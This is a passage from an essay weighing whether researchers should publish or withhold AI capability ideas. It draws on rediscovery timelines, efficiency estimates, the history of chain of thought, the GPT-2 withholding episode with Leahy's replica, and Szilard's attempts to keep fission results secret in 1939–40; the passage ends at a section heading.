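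But OpenAI's competitors knew from o1 that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked and was worth a lot of computing power. DeepSeek was already close, since it had published a mathematics model in February 2024 that used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as R1. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make the rediscovery even less independent. Someone who says nothing gives no such help, and could expect it to take longer than four months for others to find the idea.

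Random Developer's comment is somewhere in between. Developers learn very little from hearing of "a single, clever insight" compared with seeing a working model, but someone who has the insight and also says which area it is in, or what it would cost to test, starts to reveal the valuable part.

### Rediscovery by AI

AI research agents could shorten all these waits by increasing the amount of searching. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a question they had studied for about a decade, which was how certain pieces of DNA spread to many different species of bacteria. Their unpublished answer was that the pieces can take tails from different viruses, and the tails get them into different bacteria. After two days, the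 system's top-ranked hypothesis was the same.

The researchers spent most of their decade on experiments. The co-scientist did none, though news reports compared its two days with the whole decade. The same research group had also already published part of the hypothesis in a 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses in order to spread. *New Scientist* reported that the co-scientist had received this paper as background. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails come from viruses that infect different species. Penadés agreed that the pieces of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

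The researchers had also told the system what to explain. Choosing a good question is often much of the work, so the test shows less about what an agent would find unprompted. It still suggests that other people could use an agent to find a secret idea if the idea combines a few published results to answer a question many people are asking.

Software security now offers much better evidence, because AI systems have been finding many real flaws. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in April, the Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote that reports to the Linux kernel's security team had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day in about two years. Most of the recent reports were correct. Every day the team also saw two people report the same flaw after using slightly different tools, which had "never happened before".

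In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux flaw within the few days it took to fix it. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, replied that Samba was now receiving more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security flaws. That is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found in 2017, though the two figures cover different software and Bagnall's is a rough impression.

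*Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's guide to reporting flaws, now requires people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that if you found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, 2026).

The same reasoning applies to someone who finds a capability insight by asking a popular AI model how to improve training. Thousands of other people can ask the same model much the same question. Anyone with access who thinks to ask could repeat the discovery, even though it may feel unusual to the person who made it.

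Ten times as many AI agents may not find an idea ten times as fast, because their searches are not independent. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 real flaws that an AI system had originally found. Each model made four attempts per flaw. The best model found 65, and four attempts typically found 12 to 20 more flaws than one. One attempt each by four different models found 68 on average, slightly more than four attempts by the best model. All ten models together, with four attempts each and some generated background notes, found most of the easy flaws several times but still missed 11.

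Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, the security company whose system had found the flaws, and they told the models which files to examine. As with the co-scientist, this removed much of the difficulty. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports less success with six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In 18 attempts each, GPT-5.5 found the right flaw five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 not at all. AI companies have since released stronger models, and one generation of models may easily find a flaw or an idea that the previous one always missed.

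An idea also has to be tested. A computer can often confirm a security flaw in seconds, but a new training method may need weeks of experiments on expensive processors. If agents produce ten times as many ideas but a company can test only twice as many, the right idea may wait months for its test. The AI-generated proposals in Si and colleagues' experiment seemed good when written but did badly in testing, so many of the ideas waiting to be tested would be poor ones. Better judgement about what to test would speed up rediscovery more than a larger number of ideas.

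### Estimates for a secret AI idea

For an idea in a popular area, such as a better way to train reasoning models, it seems reasonable to put the chance that the idea is new, P(new), at 50% or less, because the largest developers publish little and may already be using it. If it is new, the delay before someone else finds it, D, is probably between two months and a year. DeepSeek's four months is near the short end because OpenAI had already shown that the method worked, but AI agents have become much more capable since then, which could shorten the delay.

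If the confident holder accepted a P(new) of 50% and a D of six months but kept the other estimates, the expected acceleration from publishing would fall from 210 days to about 29. The sceptical outsider's estimate would hardly change, because the outsider already used similar figures for these two terms.

An idea from a neglected area could stay secret for several years. With a P(new) of 90% and a D of three years, the confident holder's estimate would rise to about 315 days. Secrecy is therefore most useful for ideas that almost nobody else would think to try. Holders will be tempted to assume their own ideas are among these, since they seldom hear about others working on the same thing in private.

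Holders can partly check how easily others could find their idea without telling anyone about it. A holder could run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, give it the general problem that the idea solves, and ask for solutions a few hundred times. If the idea appears regularly, anyone who asks the same model the same question could have it within a day. If it never appears, that is weaker evidence of novelty, because a developer's private model may be much better. The holder also has to word the question carefully, since someone who already knows the answer can easily give it away.

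## Whether a published idea changes what AI developers do

Publishing an idea advances AI only if a developer uses it. Somebody at a company has to notice the idea, believe in it enough to try it, and get computing power for an experiment. The idea then has to work in that experiment, and again at the scale of the company's real models.

In the formula for expected acceleration, P(taken up) is the chance that all four steps succeed, assuming the idea works and is new. The confident holder put it at 80%, which requires a chance of about 95% at each step. Even the sceptical outsider's 10% requires about 56% at each step. The last step can fail even for an idea that works, because a company may test it with the wrong settings or find that it clashes with another part of training.

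### Why developers pass over good ideas

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, argued that AI companies lack the will and resources to pursue ideas more than they lack ideas. Ruthenis was replying to someone who felt that some of their ideas might never occur to anyone else. In Ruthenis's view, almost any capability insight that occurs to an alignment researcher has probably also occurred to someone at each leading company. But that person may not decide what the company works on, or may not believe in the idea enough to spend scarce computing power on it. Companies risk the most when they try ideas that might work only in very large models, because a daring change could ruin an extremely expensive training run.

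Ruthenis's example was OpenAI's o1. Its core ideas were circulating by 2022, but OpenAI seems to have needed about a year to build a prototype and two years to release a product. Outsiders can't check whether every company already has every idea, but o1's slow development suggests that having an idea is only a small part of the work.

Ruthenis advised people not to give capability insights "steam", reasoning that when everyone is discussing an idea, leading researchers are more likely to hear an argument that convinces them or to keep thinking about it until they find a version worth trying. A manager who bets on a fashionable idea also faces less embarrassment if it fails.

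That is a better argument against joining a popular discussion than against writing one obscure post. A researcher with a large audience can make an idea popular, but one with hardly any readers prevents very little by keeping quiet.

Beren Millidge, a former Conjecture researcher, wanted people to call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence that it advances real systems, at scale, by more than a typical paper at a leading conference. He also excluded ideas that the field already knew about or that were useful for safety.

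Someone who replied to Millidge, probably Steven Byrnes, found this standard too simple. The reply recommends Byrnes's policy of waiting for someone else to publish. If AI still needs a fundamentally new approach, the writer argued, somebody has almost certainly proposed it already, but it hasn't caught on because nobody has made it work well or because most people find it implausible or confusing. A random person who names the right approach does no harm, since random people make such claims all the time and "nobody listens". The same idea could be dangerous if it came from a prominent researcher, a funder or an unusually good explainer, or with code that anyone could run.

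The reply also rejected the demand that ideas be proven at scale. It argued that in a world with modern aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rockets would perform terribly for years, but work on rocket fuel would still be important progress. The writer thought the most hazardous AI research might be coming from obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models do nothing impressive. Such work could eventually matter enormously, but developers have little reason to act on one part of an unfinished theory, so publishing it would have a slow and uncertain effect.

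If the reply is right, the experiment that Random Developer declined to pay for would have made far more difference than the idea itself. Developers would probably have ignored a suggestion from an anonymous commenter, but they might have tried one that came with $20,000 worth of results. Here are some invented chances for two ways of publishing the same good idea:

| Step, for one developer | Argument by an unknown person | Working code and strong results |
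|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the idea | 20% | 90% |
| They believe in it enough to try it | 10% | 70% |
| They get the computing power | 30% | 70% |
| The idea survives at full scale | 50% | 80% |
| All four | 0.3% | 35% |

If ten developers decided independently, the chance that at least one would adopt the idea would be about 3% for the argument and 99% for the code. Both figures are too high, because developers read the same papers and share many of the same doubts.

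Muon and YaRN came with working code, and major developers adopted both. But they are famous because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the good ideas with working code that developers ignored. Developers also have reason to be wary of published ideas, since most of the transformer changes that Narang et al. and Zhao et al. retested brought no clear benefit.

AI agents are making the early steps of adopting a published idea easier. A coding agent can already run a series of experiments on a model's design, so a company could have agents try out promising ideas from papers and forums in small models. That would help unknown authors in particular. The company would still have to choose which few ideas to risk in a full-size training run.

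When a developer uses a published idea, outsiders often can't tell whether publication led it to do so. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. Jonas Geiping and colleagues had used the term in the title of a public paper 19 months earlier. OpenAI may have learned from them or may already have been working on the idea. Researchers had been building networks that reuse their own layers since at least 2018.

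### Where efficiency gains come from

The other number to estimate is g, the fraction by which an idea speeds up progress. The history of AI gives some indication of how large g can be. In a widely cited estimate, Ho and colleagues calculated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular ideas. They trained small models with and without various improvements, and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the computation. All of them together, including the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so an inventor who tests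 an idea alone may overestimate what it adds to a modern system. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times in small models.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from ideas that help more as developers use more computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of improvement using a graph of a model's ability against the logarithm of its training computation. Some improvements raise the whole line by the same amount, so they help small and large models equally. Others make the line steeper, so they matter most to developers with the most computing power.

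The transformer gained more from added computing power than the LSTM, the older network it replaced, which reads text one word at a time. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If that trend held up to 2023 computing budgets, even an early transformer would have been 352 times as efficient.

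Another big gain came from a better way to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 budgets.

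They could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes account for 88% of it if each doubling counts equally. The exact numbers are uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extend their trends to budgets many thousands of times larger, and because better settings might have made the LSTM perform better. They also left out reasoning models and everything else after 2023. Still, their results make it unlikely that many small tricks produced most of the progress.

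Someone who can test a secret idea only on a few rented processors may therefore misjudge its importance in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important idea can look modest in a small test, and that some ideas might even make small models worse. Chinchilla's rule, for example, has almost no advantage at the scale of OpenAI's original experiments, whereas the transformer was far ahead of the LSTM even in small models. An outsider with an idea like Chinchilla's might be right but unable to show it, and developers would have little reason to believe them.

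If the most valuable ideas need a lot of computing power, publishing them mainly helps the companies that already have that computing power. That makes Random Developer's fear of AGI on desktop computers less likely to come true, though a way of improving existing models that needs little computation could still spread widely.

Some ideas may also have little effect until developers have bigger computers. Economists often model AI capability C as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training, so doubling A always doubles C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to make use of them. Beyond that point, publishing a better algorithm would change nothing until developers had built more data centres. The truth is probably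 between these two models, so an idea's g may be close to zero this year and much larger in three years.

Much of the progress in AI has come from better data rather than new model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. At a fixed budget, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes 3.7 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress may come from better data and a few ideas that depend on scale. An idea for filtering text could therefore be worth more than a new architecture, although the ideas researchers keep secret seldom seem to be of this kind.

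Patel and Han also used small models, which benefit most from carefully chosen text. Large models have the capacity to learn from worse text, and many new designs were useful mainly because they kept the training of large models from breaking down. Their comparison does not measure that benefit. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which they think has produced much of the progress of the past two years.

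### How big an idea has to be

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of computation used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. An idea that makes training f times as efficient is therefore equivalent to about 365 × log f ÷ log 4.1 days of that growth.

| Efficiency gain | Example | Equivalent in budget growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.035 times | What the sceptical outsider's estimates imply | 9 days |
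| 1.1 times | The best new optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters | 25 days |
| 1.24 times | A year of published model recipes | 8 weeks |
| 3.7 times | Chinchilla's rule at 2023 budgets | 11 months |
| 4.1 times | What the confident holder's estimates imply | 1 year |
| 10 times | The move to reasoning models | 20 months |

The 1.24 figure is Patel and Han's average for 2019 to 2025, and the estimate for reasoning models comes from Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite. The confident researcher expected a working idea to put developers a year ahead. By this measure, the idea would have to produce a bigger gain than Chinchilla's rule did, and only a few ideas from the past decade were that large.

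For a one-time gain, g times D should not exceed the number of days in the last column. If an optimizer gives a 10% gain and other people would find it within six months, g is therefore about 0.14. If the optimizer certainly works, has an even chance of being new, and has a 90% chance of uptake, publishing it would put developers about 11 days ahead on average.

Large ideas may become more common. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026 onward, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If he is right, the past few years are a poor guide to the future, and a new idea could be worth far more than 25 days. Sutskever has an interest in being right, because his company has raised $3 billion and has much less to spend on computing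 than its largest rivals.

### The discovery of chain of thought

People published the idea of chain of thought long before most developers used it. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and does a limited amount of calculation before each piece. In 2020, a model usually got 17 × 24 wrong if it had to answer immediately. It did better if the prompt led it to write out the working: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and 340 + 68 is 408. Each step is easy, and the model can read its earlier results. Today's reasoning models write out their working without being prompted to.

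*NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains why the technique works better in larger models. Small models make too many mistakes to benefit much, because one mistake spoils every step after it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem only 59% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve it 95% of the time.

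GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was large enough. OpenAI limited access at first, but in July a version became available in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story. Players noticed that the game's characters failed at simple arithmetic but could often get it right if the player had them work through it step by step. Players on 4chan, an anonymous message board, discovered this by talking to Holo, a wolf goddess from a Japanese novel series.

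They told other people straight away. Gwern's reading list on the subject, *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, includes two tweets from 17 July 2020 and several 4chan posts. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Zach Robertson (2020) described on LessWrong how he got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He first had it explain a method, then used one copy of the model to pick out the next number and another to keep a running total. Robertson shared his notes, called the idea unoriginal, and thought that anyone patient "with an hour to burn" could reproduce his results.

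One reader tried the idea without success, pasting Robertson's opening question into AI Dungeon and getting back a muddled answer that recommended a function called recursive_sum(). Robertson suspected that the reader had given up too soon, and admitted that he had nearly quit several times himself. Someone at an AI company could likewise have noticed the idea, tried it once, and decided that it didn't work.

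Gwern promoted the technique too on a popular page about GPT-3. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a list of tips on the programming site GitHub, repeated Gwern's advice to phrase a task as "a multi-step reasoning process, such as a dialogue".

Other people, including members of EleutherAI, kept rediscovering chain of thought. In October 2021, OpenAI published work in which it trained models on step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. A month later, Maxwell Nye and colleagues described training models to write their working on a "scratchpad". Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the technique its name in a January 2022 paper. They put a few worked examples before each question, with no extra training. In a later version of the paper, this raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. Dozens of papers on the technique followed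 that year.

The Google paper had much the same central idea as the 4chan posts, but it also reported results from several large models on standard tests and came from a leading laboratory. This made the idea much easier to believe.

### Whether the delay slowed AI down

In February 2023, Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that people worried about AGI should avoid speeding up public progress towards it. It gave the example of chain of thought, claiming that for a few years only a small circle around AI Dungeon had known about the technique, and that this had "drastically slowed down progress". When a reader questioned this, the post's defenders replied that they had heard from several sources that the idea "was kept from spreading for a significant amount of time". They cited a Reddit comment by Gwern.

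But Gwern's own page describes the discovery as "widely discussed among GPT-3 enthusiasts". Both accounts can be partly right, because enthusiasts can discuss something widely without many researchers hearing about it. "A few years" is an exaggeration, though, since OpenAI's work on written-out solutions appeared 15 months after the first posts and the Google paper appeared after 18 months.

There is no evidence that anyone tried to keep chain of thought secret, for safety or any other reason. Conjecture's side did not name anyone who had done so or give a reason. The players posted their discovery on public sites within days, and Robertson and Gwern encouraged other people to try it. The case shows how long a good idea can go without much use in public, but it is not an example of successful secrecy.

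The reader who questioned the story thought the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive. In this reader's view, anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try having it write out the steps. People inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and it became popular when models were good enough to use it. The reader also doubted that the researchers at OpenAI and Google had got the idea from AI Dungeon.

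According to a history by the Stanford AI Lab, researchers trained models in 2017 to write out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, and did something similar for language problems in 2018. The journalist Alex Reisner argued in *The Atlantic* in April 2026 that the AI industry is "just copying a trick" that gamers on 4chan invented. The gamers were probably the first to find that GPT-3 could write out its reasoning from a prompt alone. But the earlier work makes it hard to credit them with the general idea, and the fact that they did it before Google doesn't show that Google copied them.

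Conjecture's side also argued that chain of thought made models more impressive and useful, which attracted attention and investment, and that money that arrives earlier has longer to compound. The sceptical reader agreed that any effect must have come almost entirely through investment, but asked what developers had actually gained in capability by training models to reason in steps. As far as the reader knew, ChatGPT had not been trained this way.

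That question was reasonable in early 2023 but has a clear answer now. Reasoning models are built on chain of thought, and if Ho and Berg's estimate is right, these models were worth as much as a tenfold increase in computation. The idea was therefore much more important than the sceptical reader thought. However, every developer could have read about chain of thought in the 32 months between the Google paper and the preview of o1. They still had to build better models and find a way to train the reasoning with reinforcement learning.

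A safety technique based on the same idea took a similarly long time to be adopted. In 2022 Tamera Lanham suggested in a blog post that automated tools could scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and in November 2023 Naihin and colleagues showed that this could work. Little more happened until March 2025. The Stanford AI Lab suggests that researchers lost interest because they did not think chain of thought mattered much to dangerous behaviour, and that o1 changed their minds. A paper with 41 authors followed within months, and companies began using the technique in their products in 2026.

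If developers had started using chain of thought in the summer of 2020, they would have spent much of the extra 18 months waiting for models that could make full use of it. Reasoning models might have arrived a few weeks or months sooner. Nobody can rule out a larger effect through investment, but Conjecture's side gave no evidence of one.

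## Two withheld results and what followed: GPT-2 and nuclear fission

Outsiders can rarely compare a decision to withhold a result with what happened afterwards, but two cases are well documented. In 2019 a student decided not to release his replica of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had thought too risky to publish in full. Two other students released theirs that August. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep discoveries about nuclear fission out of the journals, and historians still disagree about how much this hindered Germany.

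### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, the training code and the training text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI's safety concern was what people would do with a finished model, whereas Leake and Random Developer were concerned about bringing AGI closer.

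The method behind GPT-2 was already public. GPT-2 was a transformer with more than ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, trained on more than ten times as much text. The blogger dynomight estimates that training it took about 10²¹ calculations, which the world's fastest supercomputer of 2004 to 2008 could have done in a few weeks. Nobody did so then because nobody had the method. By 2019, a competent team could rebuild what OpenAI was withholding.

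OpenAI expected some researchers to reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit their number at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment. Many academics thought the danger was overblown, according to Fortune (2025), and some suspected a publicity stunt because OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demonstration. People were still arguing about what the decision had meant in 2025, when Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused OpenAI of rewriting its safety history.

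### Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, was then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with a transformer. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described how Google lent him a v3-512 pod, a large cluster of its AI processors, through a programme that gives researchers free computing. He believed it was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Training took about a week, with interruptions. The project took around 200 hours of his time and cost him €600 to €800.

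He put his code online straight away, with two smaller models. One of them was slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released by then. He planned to release the full model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post named after Leahy's second essay, describes what happened next. Leahy's first essay had defended the release in 11,000 words, arguing among other things that the technology might make people better at dealing with misinformation online. OpenAI contacted him almost immediately. He spent an hour talking to Jack Clark and two of the model's developers and learned more about the possible dangers, but still wasn't convinced.

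Then he talked to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, and six days after the first essay he announced that he would keep the model to himself. He stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. His new argument was that somebody would eventually build something dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. If people ridiculed or overtook anyone who delayed a release, he argued, nobody would delay releasing something dangerous.

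One reader thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately before announcing anything. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't gone public, and their conversation changed Leahy's mind. Leahy could say exactly what he had because everybody already knew what GPT-2 was. Someone with an original idea would find it harder to do the same.

There turned out to be little to withhold. With OpenAI's help, Leahy measured his model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives the results for both models, and OpenAI's announcement gives the records GPT-2 had beaten.

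| Test | Record before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 99 | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On all three tests, the copy did worse than the best systems from before GPT-2, though some of those had been trained on text similar to that in the tests. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released.

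He had assumed that the same hardware and similar code would produce a similar model. But he had used a different optimizer, collected his own text and guessed at details missing from OpenAI's paper. He had let training text mix with test text in his evaluation, and used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. The samples he had published came from a version about halfway through its training. He found these mistakes because he had told other people about the model.

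Leahy thought he knew what had gone wrong and could easily fix it, but he left the model as it was. He said he was still withholding it because somebody might save computing by using it as a starting point for a better model, and because releasing it would undermine his message. He agreed with a reader that the decision was mostly symbolic, and admitted that the model's failure had, if anything, tempted him to release it and move on.

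His code stayed public throughout. Anyone with a similar machine and better settings could have used it to train the model he was holding back.

### The Brown copy and the full release

In August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement, two master's students at Brown University released a working 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and hardly changed its settings. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied it. The copy scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests.

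The Brown team argued that if two beginners could do this, many others could too, so withholding the model protected nobody. They also pointed to evidence that large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models had written. Like Leahy, they had considered misuse, but they reached the opposite conclusion. Because either party could publish alone, the Brown team's decision to publish settled the matter, as the model of several holders predicts.

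If Leahy's model had been as good as he first believed, withholding it would have kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for two months at most, from 1 July until some time in August. OpenAI withheld its model for longer, but this delayed public access to a full-size GPT-2 by only about six months.

OpenAI had meanwhile released larger versions in May and August. It had also watched forums where people might plan to misuse the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some people there had discussed misuse, but they seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning about the model was an attention hazard, because it created some of the interest that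 OpenAI was worried about.

They also concluded that "security through obscurity" would no longer work, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had described and released. OpenAI published the full version in November. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

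The Brown copy had been available for about three months by then, and OpenAI had still seen no significant attempt at misuse. This suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger but doesn't prove it, since monitoring forums would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. The delay did give four universities time to study the model, including how easily people could detect its writing and how extremists might use it.

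Looking back on the episode in 2024, Clark wrote that forecasts of AI risks tend to come true at some point if they rest on a good understanding of the technology, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought this was a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify acting now. In another passage, excerpted in *GPT2 Five Years On*, he recommended policies that would be good in any future over a confident bet on one. He still supported the original announcement's proposal that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

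Willison added that training a model of GPT-2's class now cost about $20. The Brown copy had cost 2,500 times as much five years earlier. Keeping a finished model secret quickly stops being useful, since even people with no new ideas can soon afford to make their own.

Leahy had hoped to help establish a habit of caution, and for a while there were signs of one. Solaiman and colleagues noted that Grover's developers had also released their model in stages and that the company Hugging Face had kept some of its models private. But according to Wikipedia, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI in July 2020, and its first aim was to reproduce OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.

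### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

People who worry about AI have long been interested in Szilard. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study by Katja Grace, who set out to check the common story that he foresaw nuclear weapons years in advance and reduced the danger.

In 1933 Szilard realized that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more neutrons, and each of those could do the same to another nucleus, the reaction would multiply and release enormous energy. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that Britain's leading physicists reacted coolly. They disliked secrecy, suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and thought his chain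 reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

Szilard's idea lacked a suitable reaction until January 1939, when physicists learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After the news of fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week. Szilard's secret had been safest before then, when nobody, including him, knew how to make a chain reaction work. An idea can therefore stay rare for years and then quickly become obvious, and the first person to have it can't control when that happens.

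By then Szilard was in New York, where Fermi had just joined Columbia University. Szilard asked him for secrecy through a colleague, Isidor Rabi, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when Rabi pressed him, put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Both Szilard and Fermi thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unproven idea and Szilard by preparing for it to be true.

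Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on whether a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, and how many. In March 1939, Joliot's team in Paris became the first to publish that it does release some. Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues had independently found the same thing and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

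At the end of March, Szilard's group cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would go on submitting papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

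Joliot's final reply, a week later, read "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW REGARDS JOLIOT". Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, put the refusal down to a single American letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart, who used the French team's papers and later testimony, found several more reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science and, like Fermi and Bohr, thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.
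- The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.
- They did not believe every laboratory would keep to such a pact. If they stayed silent while others published, they might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
- An American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington group had beaten them to their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already.

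Joliot's team in Paris, like Fermi, also assumed that physicists everywhere were racing to measure these neutrons, but Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment. Overestimating the competition made silence look pointless to the French, when it might have gained some time. People with a secret idea often make the opposite mistake and assume that nobody else is close to it.

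On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Columbia's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, but the French paper convinced many physicists that one could happen. The true figure is about 2.5. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and officials held a secret meeting on fission by the end of the month. Published ideas have seldom had an effect so quickly. Developers took years to make full use of chain of thought, but here governments on the brink of war heard about a possible weapon from their own leading scientists.

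Szilard's group had given up by then. He later recalled that Columbia decided to publish because Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, and concluded that they had leaked. Szilard himself had told the physicist in confidence.

### The papers withheld in 1940

Szilard had more success the following year. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper calculating that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. By his own account, he also threatened to publish it unless the US government asked him not to and began to take the research seriously. He wanted both to keep the bomb from Germany and to get the United States working on it.

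That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor of this kind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that uranium can capture them more easily. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap, but it would work only if it absorbed hardly any neutrons. The measurement was encouraging, and Szilard suggested keeping it secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he gave way after the head of Columbia's physics department sided with Szilard.

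In May Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard's advice about a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also split. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. Three weeks later two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the same process, and scientists in Britain protested. A voluntary agreement does little to keep results secret if people outside it can't tell which results are sensitive.

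The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, to set up a committee that screened fission papers before publication. Journal editors agreed, and within weeks the committee was withholding every important American result. By June 1940 the German army was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the screening six months earlier.

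### Whether the graphite secret mattered

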